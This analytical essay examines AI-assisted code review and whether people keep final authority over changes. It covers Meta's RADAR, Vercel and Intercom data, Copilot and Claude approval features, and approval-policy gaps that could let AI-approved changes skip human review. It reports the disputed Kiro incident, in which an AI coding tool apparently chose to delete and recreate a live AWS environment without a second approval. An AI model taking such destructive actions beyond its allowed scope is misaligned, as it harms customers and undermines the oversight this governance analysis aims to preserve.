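Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the number of diffs per developer rose by 51 per cent, and AI agents accounted for more than 80 per cent of the rise. The number of significant lines in each diff landed by a person rose by 105.9 per cent. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to read. The share of diffs that get a review within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups have had thousands waiting for review.

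RADAR first checks who or what wrote the diff.

| Source of the diff | Main entry conditions | Required risk score | AI review of each diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed, predictable edit | Meta has approved the program | None | No |
| A program that uses AI to make bulk edits | Meta has approved its set-up | Safest 20% by default | Yes |
| A "runbook", a standard set of instructions for Meta's AI coding tool | 60 days without an incident, few reverts and few rejections by people | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
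| A person | Suitable role and experience, and a team with engineers on call | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

Meta treats fixed edits much as ITIL treats standard changes, approving them once in advance. For AI-written diffs, a runbook that has caused an incident loses its eligibility, even if another runbook that makes the same type of edit keeps its own. Meta also caps the number of diffs a runbook can produce in a day, at between 10 and 2,000. The caps limit the damage if a trusted runbook starts to make a bad edit, although 2,000 diffs could still do a lot of harm.

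RADAR always excludes open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. Among diffs written by people, it also excludes those that are still in progress, that a reviewer has already rejected, or that contain files or phrases on its blocklists.

The diff must then have a low enough risk score. Each part of the company can set its own threshold, and one has relaxed its threshold for diffs from bots so much that the score hardly matters. For those diffs, RADAR relies on its other checks and on an AI reviewer.

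The AI reviewer sorts each edit in a diff into categories. Safe categories include removing unused code, adding tests or log messages, and reorganising code without changing what it does. Warning signs include complex edits, logic errors, slow code and security holes. The diff passes only if every edit is safe and the model states a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign sends the diff to a person. The confidence figure is probably the weakest part of this check, because models have no fixed scale for such numbers.

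If an AI-written diff passes the checks, it lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A passing diff written by a person can land immediately and be reviewed later, and it needs no human review if it also passes stricter checks. The author can always ask for a reviewer. RADAR would probably send the payment timeout change to a colleague, because it affects how the service behaves and doesn't fit any of the safe categories.

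### RADAR's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs, at a peak of about 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that its diffs are reverted (undone after landing) a third as often as other diffs and cause production incidents a fiftieth as often. They conclude that layered automation can relieve the shortage of reviewers without making production less safe.

RADAR picks diffs that were already unlikely to fail, so the figures don't show that machine review is as good as human review. In Meta's 2023 data, the safest half of diffs by risk score caused only 11.5 per cent of the serious incidents, about an eighth as many as the riskiest half. That gap comes from ranking alone, without machine review. RADAR also requires a clean record from its runbooks and mostly accepts simple edits such as removing unused code, which would widen the gap. The comparison group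 also includes every diff RADAR rejected as too risky.

Meta's way of counting may also make RADAR's results look better than they are. Both rates are "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which include about 204,000 diffs that RADAR did not land. If the incidents and reverts came only from the diffs it landed, the rates per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would still be far lower than the rate for other diffs, at about one thirty-first of it, but the revert rate would be more than half the rate for other diffs.

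Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that other differences could influence the results. A fair test would send a random half of the diffs that RADAR would approve to a human reviewer. If other diffs still cause serious incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17 per cent, the diffs RADAR approves cause them at about 0.0034 per cent. At that rate, detecting a 30 per cent difference would take several million diffs in each half, which is most of a year's work at RADAR's peak volume. Reverts are more common, so a smaller test could measure those.

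*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that Meta ran on its riskiest diffs. The trial measured comments, revisions and risk scores, but not incidents.

A footnote in the RADAR paper comes closer to measuring d. Meta's experts examined every incident from RADAR's diffs and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But the experts knew how each case had turned out. There were also probably only about 18 incidents, judging by the rates above, and finding that reviewers would have caught none of 18 is still consistent with a d of up to 15 per cent.

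RADAR can make sense even if its AI reviewer is worse than a person. With a failure rate of 0.0034 per cent, a d of 30 per cent and a cost of $100 per human review, human review would pay for itself only if the average incident cost about $10 million. With the higher failure rate per landed diff, the figure would be about $6 million. The best argument for RADAR is therefore that these diffs rarely fail. The calculation leaves out other benefits of human review, such as spreading knowledge of the code, which Meta would lose as more diffs skip human review.

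Adams and colleagues also report that incidents did not increase when Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25 per cent of diffs to the safest 50 per cent. The evidence for this is weak because they give one incident rate for all 535,290 diffs, without separate rates for before and after the change. RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31 per cent after the change, but without the earlier rate we cannot tell how much of that was due to the new threshold.

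RADAR's reported reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff also can't be right as written, because a 100 per cent reduction would bring the time to zero. DX, a company that studies developer productivity, interprets the figure in *What are code reviews even for* as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70 per cent. A diff that used to take ten hours would then take about three. If Meta meant that the old time was 330 per cent longer than the new one, the diff would take about 2.3 hours, a reduction of 77 per cent. The RADAR paper doesn't give the two medians needed to settle the question. It also reports that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35 per cent.

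### Comparing low-risk changes with each other

Vercel's comparison is fairer than Meta's but much smaller. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped human review and two (0.39 per cent) of the 513 that still had one. Both groups were labelled low-risk, which removes much of the selection bias that affects Meta's figures. But engineers could ask for a review when they were unsure, so the reviewed group may have been riskier. Even if the true revert rate were 0.39 per cent, a group of 671 would have no reverts about 7 per cent of the time. The result suggests that skipping review did little harm, but it can't show that review has no effect.

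The time savings are easier to see. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours, down from 24.7. This faster review is important because time spent on harmless changes delays the review of dangerous ones.

*AI is approving our pull requests* reports that Intercom, a customer-service software company, approves over 19 per cent of its pull requests without a human reviewer. Its AI reviewer does not approve large ones, which gives engineers a reason to break their work into pieces that are easier to reverse. Intercom also reports that it reverts 0.53 per cent of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39 per cent of those written by people. These figures group changes by who wrote them rather than who reviewed them. If engineers give AI the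 routine work and keep the difficult work, the gap would appear even with the same type of review for every change.

### Catching changes that take the wrong route

A risky change that gets a low score can pass through the system without anyone looking at it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns about this problem in its discussion of "fast lanes" for low-risk changes. It recommends an extra check of the routing decisions and continuous monitoring of how the system classifies changes.

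A company can check its fast lane by sending a small random share of the changes to a person. Suppose it automatically approves 10,000 changes a year and has people review 500 of them. If the reviewers find serious faults in five, about 100 of the 10,000 probably had one. The true number is likely to be higher, because the reviewers will miss some faults. The company also learns what its reviewers can catch in changes that a machine has passed, which helps it estimate d.

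A percentile threshold also needs regular checks because it controls how many changes get through, not how safe they are. If AI agents start to write riskier code across the company, a system that approves the safest half of changes will still approve half, even though those changes may fail more often than the ones it approved a year earlier. Vercel set limits before its experiment started and would have ended it if reverts or rollbacks had exceeded three times their usual rate. It also ran the classifier silently for about three weeks, then showed engineers the labels, and only afterwards let the labels replace a reviewer.

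Anyone who can edit the routing rules can control which changes people review. At the software company Ona, according to Benjamin Stark, any change to the criteria or to the AI reviewer's instructions needs approval from the head of product design and engineering. Replacing the AI model counts as a material change to the policy. A new model may score the same edit differently, so keeping the old threshold could let through changes that the old model would have sent to a person.

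## What counts as human final authority

Human final authority over a particular change means that the change cannot take effect until a person, who can refuse it, has made a decision. Routing rules like Vercel's let people decide which kinds of changes need a reader, but nobody has to read the changes that the rules let through. A company that uses such rules may still say that people have the final word, but those changes don't meet this stricter definition.

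### Four questions about an approval

Four questions help to establish whether an arrangement meets that definition, and how much the person's authority is worth.

- Who can refuse the change? It may be the author, a colleague, the owner of the code or a manager. An author can always withdraw a change, but they already think it is a good idea, so their own approval is not an independent check.
- Before what point can they refuse it? A refusal before the merge keeps a fault out of the shared codebase, and a refusal before the release still keeps it away from customers. After the release, a person can only undo the change.
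- What information do they have? A reviewer of the payment timeout may see the new number, the test results and a risk score, but not how slowly the banks respond in December.
- Can the change proceed without them? If the reviewer is ill for a week, the change either waits or goes live anyway.

A person can have final authority even when poorly informed. A manager who approves forty tickets in five minutes without opening them still has final authority under the definition, because the manager could have refused any of them and none could have proceeded without the manager's approval. But authority exercised this way protects customers very little.

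The table applies the questions to seven common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Until when | What they usually know | Can the change proceed without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gives advice only | Whoever could refuse before | Same as before | The change and the machine's findings | Depends on the other rules |
| Warning that the author may bypass | The author | Merge or release | The warning and their own work | No, but nobody else has to agree |
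| Required human approval | A reviewer or manager | Merge or release | The change, plus any analysis | No |
| Machine approval with a veto window | Anyone who looks in time | End of the window | The change, if they notice it | Yes |
| Deferred review | Nobody; a reviewer can ask for a reversal | – | The change and perhaps its early effects | Yes |
| One approval for a whole class of changes | Whoever approves the class | Before the first change in the class | The procedure, but not each change | Yes, once they approve the class |
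| No human review | Nobody | – | – | Yes |

Only required human approval guarantees that someone with final authority considers each change. AI review can add advice without replacing that approval. The findings in Anthropic's *Code Review*, for example, neither approve nor block a pull request, so a team that already requires a colleague's approval keeps that requirement. A warning that the author can bypass also leaves the decision to a person, but that person is the one who wanted the change.

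A veto window, which Meta's RADAR uses for some AI-written diffs, can look much like required approval, but the change goes live if nobody responds. Suppose a machine approves a change to the payment timeout on Friday evening and gives the team 24 hours to object. If everyone has gone home, the change goes live on Saturday without anyone having made a decision. The company could turn the window into required approval by making the change wait until someone agrees to it.

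### When Copilot's approval counts

By default, GitHub's Copilot only gives advice. Each of its reviews now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment does not count towards the conditions for merging. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit an approval that does count (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). They can control this for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and they can limit Copilot to certain file paths.

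The effect depends on how many approvals the repository requires. If it requires one, Copilot's can be the only one. The author may still merge the change, but nobody else has to look at it. If it requires two, another AI tool might supply the second. Several companies sell tools that can approve changes, including cubic's *Auto-approval*, which is off by default, and the agents described in Tech Dev Notes' *Approval Agents* (2026), from a copy of the documentation for the coding tool Cursor. Requiring more approvals therefore doesn't guarantee a human one, so the team needs a rule that names the people who must approve.

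If a team also let Copilot approve pull requests from GitHub's own coding agent, and had no other rule requiring a person, one product could write and approve a change.

Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests using path limits to let Copilot approve changes to documentation and test data while people still decide on changes to authentication and payments. A person would then have final authority over a change to a payment timeout, but the only person with authority over a correction to a help page would be whoever wrote it. A company using these limits could accurately say which changes a person approves, but not that a person approves every change.

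### Claude Ship and its approval policy

When Anthropic launched its Code Review tool in March 2026, it said the tool would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call", but in November it too released a product that can approve them. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents that work together. Code Review looks for faults. PR Steward repairs failed tests, resolves conflicts with other people's edits and responds to review comments, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals then applies a policy the team has written, and can approve a change if the policy allows it.

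The policy is a file in the repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, each rule in the file covers certain paths and sets how many people must approve a change to them (the number of "seats") and whether Claude may approve. A company could require two people for its billing code and one for its test data. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of lines changed, or on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. If several rules match, the strictest applies.

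The author of a pull request can fill a seat, so a rule with two seats requires only one colleague, and a rule with one seat requires nobody except the author. With no seats, a bot's pull request can merge before any person has looked at it.

Anthropic also lists less obvious gaps. The policy blocks nothing unless the team makes its check required in GitHub. If GitHub's own rules require one approval, Claude's approval can satisfy them. Giving Claude permission to approve doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor a machine has reviewed, unless the team requires a successful review first. The policy can't use test results either, so the team has to require the tests separately.

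Who controls the approval policy also matters. At GitHub, administrators decide whether Copilot may approve changes. Once a company meets the set-up conditions for Claude Approvals, anyone who can merge a policy file into the main codebase can turn the product on. An owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off for everyone. In a repository with weak rules, one developer could remove the requirement for a colleague's approval with a single merge.

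Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, accepts the idea of an approval policy but criticises the permissive one that Anthropic offers as a starting point, because it doesn't guard the files that steer a team's AI agents. An edit to those files may do more harm than an edit to the payment code, because it can affect every later approval.

Mawer also argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. The argument is strong because missing a dangerous change does much more harm than giving a safe one extra review. Even a good classifier will label some dangerous changes as low-risk, as Vercel's does, and those changes still get the team's ordinary review unless the classifier can remove reviewers. But a classifier that only adds reviewers cannot reduce the workload of a team that already has too much to review, and reducing that workload is the main reason to buy such a product.

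Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe mode, in which Claude posts what the policy would decide without enforcing it. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's own use. After a customer misunderstood some documentation, a product manager asked Claude whether a fix was under way, and Claude opened a pull request with one. Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer signed off, the change passed Claude Approvals, and it merged that evening. This is about as easy a case as a team could choose, since a bad sentence in a manual takes little effort to correct.

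### A company that moved human review to Fridays

*10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, a post from the software company Mirage, describes a less drastic policy than its title on a discussion forum suggests. The forum title was "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore."

Mirage used to require an engineer's approval on every pull request. In a year, the number of code changes rose by 146 per cent after adjusting for headcount, and changes spent a long time waiting for approval. The company then divided its codebase by path. Any change that touches infrastructure, login tokens, the database structure or certain other sensitive files still needs approval from someone other than the author. For everything else, approval from an AI reviewer built on Claude Opus is enough. The system treats any recommendation other than a clear approval as a request for changes.

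Every week, people review all the changes that the AI approved. Because this review happens after the merge, only the author has final authority over a low-risk change. If merges are spread evenly through the week, a change waits about three and a half days on average for human review. A company that releases in slow waves, as AWS does, might catch a fault before it reached every customer, but one that releases each change within minutes would find faults only after they had reached customers.

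Whether a person must approve a change to the payment timeout depends on whether the file containing it is on the list of paths. Mirage's list includes the file that holds its software's runtime environment settings, so a person would have to approve the edit if the timeout were there. The AI could approve the same edit alone if an engineer had written the number into an ordinary source file.

### Emergency fixes

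Suppose the three-second timeout has gone live and 5 per cent of purchases are failing. At two in the morning, the on-call engineer wants to restore the old value. If the shop takes $600,000 an hour, waiting thirty minutes for a colleague to wake up and review the change would cost about $15,000 in sales. Many organisations therefore skip peer review in emergencies.

The engineer on call can still refuse the change, so a human makes the decision. But the engineer also wrote the change, has only a few minutes to look into the problem and is under pressure to act. Some organisations keep a second person involved by naming them in advance. GitLab's rule for hard freezes, for example, makes the incident manager a second approver. An incident manager who is already awake can agree to a one-line fix in seconds.

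AI agents can strengthen or weaken the emergency process. If an agent drafts the fix and the engineer decides whether to apply it, the fix gets a review that it would not otherwise have had. If the agent also applies the fix, the process loses its only human decision.

### Automatic rollback

A machine may have the power to stop a release but not to start one, as with the automatic rollbacks at AWS or, more simply, a failed test that blocks an approved change. This is compatible with human final authority, because the definition only requires that nothing proceeds without a person's agreement.

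An automatic rollback does alter the live system, though, and no one approves it at the time. The usual defence is that people approved the earlier version when it was first released. That is normally good enough, but not if circumstances have changed since then. The earlier version may contain a security hole that the new one was meant to close, or may be unable to read data that the new one has already saved. A person therefore needs to be able to stop a rollback, or to exempt a particular release beforehand.

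The pipeline should also not retry the release by itself. The person who approved it did not know it would set off an alarm, and might well decide differently now.

### The argument for approving every change

These arrangements leave open whether a company ought to have a person approve each change. One argument that it should has three premises:

1. Someone must answer for every release.
2. Only people can answer for a release.
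3. A person can answer for a release only if they could have refused that particular change, and had adequate information about it.

If all three premises are true, every release needs a person who could have refused it and knew enough to judge it. That person could be the author, so the argument doesn't establish a need for an independent reviewer. It also doesn't establish that the change must wait for approval, because someone who knew about the change and had a day to veto it had the power to refuse it. A supporter of required approval has to add the premise that silence should not count as a decision, which seems right when notices are easy to miss.

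Answering for a release means explaining why it went ahead, putting right any harm and accepting the consequences. One objection to the first premise is that companies learn more from an incident when they aren't looking for someone to blame. Amazon, for example, describes its incident reviews as a way to learn from any event. But engineers can't learn much unless someone can explain why the change seemed safe, so the premise still holds if answering for a release doesn't have to mean taking the blame.

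The second premise also holds up fairly well. Smith points out that an AI reviewer can't lose its job and doesn't attend the meeting where a team goes over what went wrong. A model can give reasons for its approval, which is part of answering for it, but it can't compensate a customer. A company can, and courts treat companies as answerable for what they do. But a company acts through people, and someone in it decided to let the model approve changes. That person could answer for the release, so the premise doesn't favour a human reviewer over a human who sets the policy.

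Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a software vendor, argues that requiring approval for each action creates a queue that people learn to clear. It favours a boundary that someone sets in advance and the system enforces, with a record of what happened inside it. Ordinary management often works like this. A bank manager answers for loans that staff grant under a lending policy without seeing each application, and an organisation that approves a standard change answers for every use of the procedure.

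The reply is that people can answer for a policy only as far as they can foresee what it will allow. Suppose the head of engineering approves a rule that any configuration edit under ten lines goes live if the tests pass. The timeout change meets the rule, but the head of engineering never considered timeouts and had no reason to think about subscription renewals. Afterwards they can explain why they thought small edits were safe, but not why anyone thought three seconds was long enough.

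The strength of this reply depends on the policy. If a program makes one fixed edit, such as updating the year in a copyright notice, whoever approves the program knows nearly everything about each change it will make. If a policy lets a model approve any change it classifies as low-risk, the person who approves the policy doesn't know which changes the model will accept. They are relying on its past error rate, much as the bank manager relies on a loan officer's record. That can be reasonable, but it requires continuing evidence about the error rate and someone with the power to withdraw the policy.

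The reply also applies to human reviewers. A colleague who approves the timeout without knowing about the renewals can't explain why three seconds was long enough either. Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, writes that engineers have learned to understand software mainly by writing it. If a machine writes the code, the author may understand it little better than the reviewer, and neither may have what the third premise calls adequate information. Majors still does not recommend abandoning code review.

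Reviewers also need time to become adequately informed. Financial firms in the FCA's review averaged nearly a hundred changes a day, and reading each change for ten minutes would take about sixteen hours. With only four hours available, a firm's reviewers could spend two and a half minutes on every change or ten minutes on a quarter of them. By the third premise's standard, reviewers who spend only two and a half minutes on each change may be unable to answer for any of them.

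The third premise is too strong as a rule for all changes. Approving a policy is enough if the policy is narrow enough for a person to foresee what it permits, and that person can see the results and withdraw the policy. When the danger depends on facts about a single change, as it does with the timeout, someone has to know those facts and be able to refuse the change. This distinction is hard to apply because a company has to sort its changes into these two groups before it knows which ones are dangerous.

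### How to enforce a human decision

A written policy can't stop anyone from merging a change, so organisations use technical controls. The basic one is a protected branch, a copy of the code, usually the main one, that people can change only through a pull request that meets the rules. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* can stop people from pushing edits straight to the main branch and from approving changes they wrote or contributed to.

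A reviewer's power to refuse a change also needs protection. A GitHub reviewer can block a pull request by requesting changes, but until recently anyone who could edit the repository could dismiss that review and unblock the merge, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Teams can now choose who can dismiss a review. Without that limit, an author with editing rights could overrule the colleague who refused the change.

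Path rules that require a named owner's approval should cover the files that contain the approval rules, as well as obvious candidates such as payment code. Mirage treats its own list of high-risk paths as high-risk, so a person has to approve any change to it. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. A pull request could still loosen the rules for later ones if nobody noticed the edit before it merged.

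An approval should also apply only to the exact version that the reviewer saw. Otherwise an engineer could get approval for a three-second timeout and then change it to one second. GitHub cancels approvals from both Copilot and human reviewers when someone adds new edits. This rule becomes more burdensome when an agent such as PR Steward keeps repairing a pull request, because each repair after the approval sends the change back to the reviewer. But if approvals survive small repairs, a machine can make the last edit without any person seeing it. A team could avoid most of the repeated reviews by asking for human approval only after the agent has finished.

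AI agents need their own accounts. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, /ship, with which Claude opens a pull request in the developer's name. One advantage is that a rule against approving one's own work still applies to the developer. But an agent with all of a developer's permissions might also be able to approve a colleague's change, and the records would show a human approval. With a separate account, the company can limit what the agent may do and tell afterwards which decisions it made.

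If an agent has its own account and is the author on record, the developer who told it what to write may count as an independent reviewer. That developer could then request a change and approve it, which would defeat the separation of duties. The company has to treat whoever instructed the agent as an author too.

As a further safeguard, the /ship command does not commit edits to files that set rules, including everything in the folder that holds the approval policy, so a developer must commit those by hand. Another tool, or the same agent working without the command, might still edit those files, so the team also needs named owners for them.

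### The Kiro incident at AWS

Protected branches do not stop an agent that can change the live system directly. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, was interrupted in one region after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon and the press disagree about the cause.

Rosner-Uddin's Financial Times story *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) gave the first public account of a 13-hour interruption. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed the AI tool Kiro to make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. They also described an earlier disruption involving another tool,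 Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), not AI, and that the same problem could have arisen with any tool or with manual work. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In a public rebuttal, Amazon added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

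The two accounts of the December event are compatible on many points. The permissions could have been too broad, and Kiro could also have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but the tool still matters because a person might have hesitated or asked a colleague before deleting a live environment. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't discuss how the decision to delete was made.

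The missing second approval matters more here than the label. Amazon hasn't said whether Kiro asked before the deletion or, if it did, what the engineer saw. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, a person had final authority, but it was the same person who had set the task, perhaps without a clear warning of what would happen. If Kiro didn't ask, nobody decided on the deletion. Either way, without a second approver, the main safeguard was one engineer's permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it saw the same weakness.

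A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after outages at Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that Amazon prepared for a meeting. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", but Fortune (2026) reports that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Requiring a senior engineer's approval would let that engineer refuse an AI-assisted change, but it would help only if the engineer had the time and information to judge the change.

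Kiro now asks people for permission less often. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) announced in November that a model can approve the agent's routine actions, block those it considers unsafe and consult the user when it is unsure. Users had been approving 97.1 per cent of Kiro's requests for permission, and some had switched the requests off. Most of these requests concern steps such as running a test, which are harmless on a developer's own machine. If the agent holds production permissions, however, approving the same kind of request may be the last human decision before a change reaches customers. A company can separate the two situations by giving the agent no direct access to production, so that anything it writes has to go through the pipeline and its release gates.

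## Whether human approval stops bad changes

Human approval of a release protects customers only if the reviewer rejects changes that would have failed or gets them fixed first. In the cost rule for reviews, d is the share of failures that a review prevents. Nobody has measured d well for production incidents, so the evidence has to come from approval records, surveys and experiments on reviewer behavior.

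### What release boards approve

The largest set of approval records comes from British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019, and 1.6 per cent of them caused an incident. Among the nearly 68,000 major changes, the rate was 3.8 per cent. Change advisory boards, one of the main controls on major changes, approved over 90 per cent of those they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA suggests that many boards act more as "flight control" than as a check on whether changes are sound.

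The figures are consistent with boards preventing either a small share of incidents or most of them, though they look bad for the boards. Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and approves 900, or 90 per cent, and 3.8 per cent of the approved changes, about 34, cause an incident. If the board picked its 100 rejections at random, they would have caused about four more incidents, so the board prevented about a tenth of the total. If all 100 would have caused incidents, it prevented about three-quarters.

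Even a board that rejects nothing may prevent failures, because teams prepare for its questions. An engineer who has to present a change to the payment timeout might ask colleagues about it the day before, learn that subscription renewals depend on the payment service, and withdraw the request. The board's records would show no rejection. To find out how often this happens, a firm would need to record which requests teams withdraw or amend before the meeting, and why.

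The higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show that boards are useless either, because firms send boards the changes most likely to go wrong. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and on changes that nobody could break into smaller parts. We don't know what the failure rate would have been without the boards.

Firms shorten the usual checks for emergency changes, which allows a rough comparison. The firms made more than 33,000 emergency changes, and 1.5 per cent caused a new incident, slightly below the average for all changes. If the full process prevented most failures, emergency changes should cause incidents clearly more often. But many of them may be simple repairs, and the FCA notes that staff may not log a new incident when one is already open for the same problem.

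The FCA also found fewer failures at firms that released smaller changes more often, and at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. These correlations may not be causal, because capable engineers and modern systems could explain the frequent releases, the stable governance and the low number of failures.

### Surveys of outside approval

DORA's 2019 report found that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team made software delivery worse. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was linked to a lower failure rate. People far from a change may not understand what it will do. Waiting for their approval also leads teams to release larger batches less often, which DORA linked to more failures.

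Large batches make it harder to find what broke a service. If a team releases 20 changes one at a time and the service breaks, the latest change is the likely cause. If it releases all 20 together, the cause could be any one of them or an interaction within any of the 190 possible pairs.

An important weakness of the survey evidence is that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, as DORA itself observes. Heavy approval would then go together with frequent failures even if the approvals helped. Finding no evidence that boards reduce failures is also weaker than finding evidence that they don't. DORA also found that teams did better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved, even under a formal process.

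DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the programme's *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the effect on delivery as higher throughput but often lower stability. TechTarget (2025) reports that 59 per cent of the survey's respondents said AI had improved their code. Both findings could be true, because a team that writes better code can still break the service more often if it releases much more of it.

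The latest report, which Kodus' *DORA 2026* identifies as *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, estimates the financial return on AI tools. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 per cent in the report's model after a company adopts AI. If the company also doubles its output from 1,000 changes to 2,000, failures rise from 50 to 120.

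According to the same post, the report also found two far larger increases, of 242 per cent in incidents per pull request and nearly 60 per cent in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same companies, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about half, yet the post also describes rising output. The figures probably come from different samples, so the 242 per cent figure in particular needs caution.

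### Meta's trial on its riskiest diffs

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of extra scrutiny from the reasons a change received it. Paraspatki and colleagues ran one at Meta for five weeks on 15,794 diffs, the riskiest 5 per cent by the company's risk score. About half went through ordinary review. For the rest, software assigned an additional reviewer who knew the files and had worked with the author. Authors saw a warning if they tried to land a diff without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. They could bypass the warning by giving a brief reason, or clear the risk flag beforehand by adding a safe rollback plan.

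| Outcome | Difference from ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Diffs that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Long comments from reviewers | +9% |
| All comments from reviewers | +6.18% |
| Number of people commenting | +5.63% |
| Versions of the diff | +4.89% |
| Time reviewers spent actively reading | +0.97% |
| Time from publication to landing | +0.45% |
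| Rejections | No significant difference |

These differences are relative, so if authors normally abandon 10 per cent of their risky diffs, a rise of 13.09 per cent brings the figure to 11.3 per cent. Abandonments rose but rejections did not, which also supports the defence of release boards, since scrutiny can stop a change without anyone formally refusing it.

The trial shows that a small intervention can produce more discussion while adding almost no time. It doesn't show that production became safer, because Meta did not measure incidents. The model itself produced the risk scores that fell, and authors who saw the warning had another reason to lower them, because a lower score spared them the extra review. As during Meta's freezes, some authors may have lowered the score by splitting a diff rather than making it safer, which could also explain some of the abandoned diffs. Paraspatki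 and colleagues acknowledge that better scores and longer discussions may not mean fewer incidents.

Meta could probably learn more from the same diffs. In its 2023 data, the riskiest 5 per cent of diffs caused serious incidents 0.88 per cent of the time. At that rate, the 7,981 diffs in the control group would cause about 70 serious incidents. If the extra reviewer prevented 30 per cent of these, a trial of this size would have about an even chance of detecting the difference. Even an inconclusive result would help rule out very large values of d.

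Reading time rose only modestly even though another person joined the review. Either the added reviewers read little, or others read less once an expert was involved. In a second trial, on 5,372 diffs, Meta used a new model to choose the expert. Reading time rose by 10.79 per cent, and the chosen reviewers commented 9.94 per cent more and accepted 7.77 per cent more diffs. Total comments, rejections and abandonments did not change significantly, so the main gain was that the chosen reviewer was more likely to take part in the review.

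### What reviewers find when a machine has gone first

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch faults by planting some and counting how many the reviewers find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with a total of 48 planted issues. Some were serious, such as a function that converted numbers to the wrong base, and most made the code harder to maintain. In each of the 72 reviews, the developer started with no prior review, a review by ChatGPT, or a perfect review that listed every planted issue and that the researchers presented as automatic.

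| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average issues in the developer's final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept an average of 89 per cent of the issues ChatGPT raised and submitted longer reviews, but they found no more of the planted issues than developers working alone. The additional issues were mostly minor. The supplied reviews did not make developers more confident. They did not save time either, even when they were perfect, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

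ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted issues. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reached 71 per cent. They reached only 50 per cent, so they found about one in seven of the issues ChatGPT missed. This is a rough estimate, since it mixes an average with a median and the issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. The experiment was also small, and its statistical model is compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a given issue.

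ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, and current review agents find more faults. That raises the total caught but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent finds 61 per cent of faults, GitHub's estimate for the middle tier of Copilot's reviewer. If people find one in seven of the faults it misses, the two together catch about 67 per cent. If people instead search as carefully as they would alone, and find half of the faults it misses, the total is about 80 per cent.

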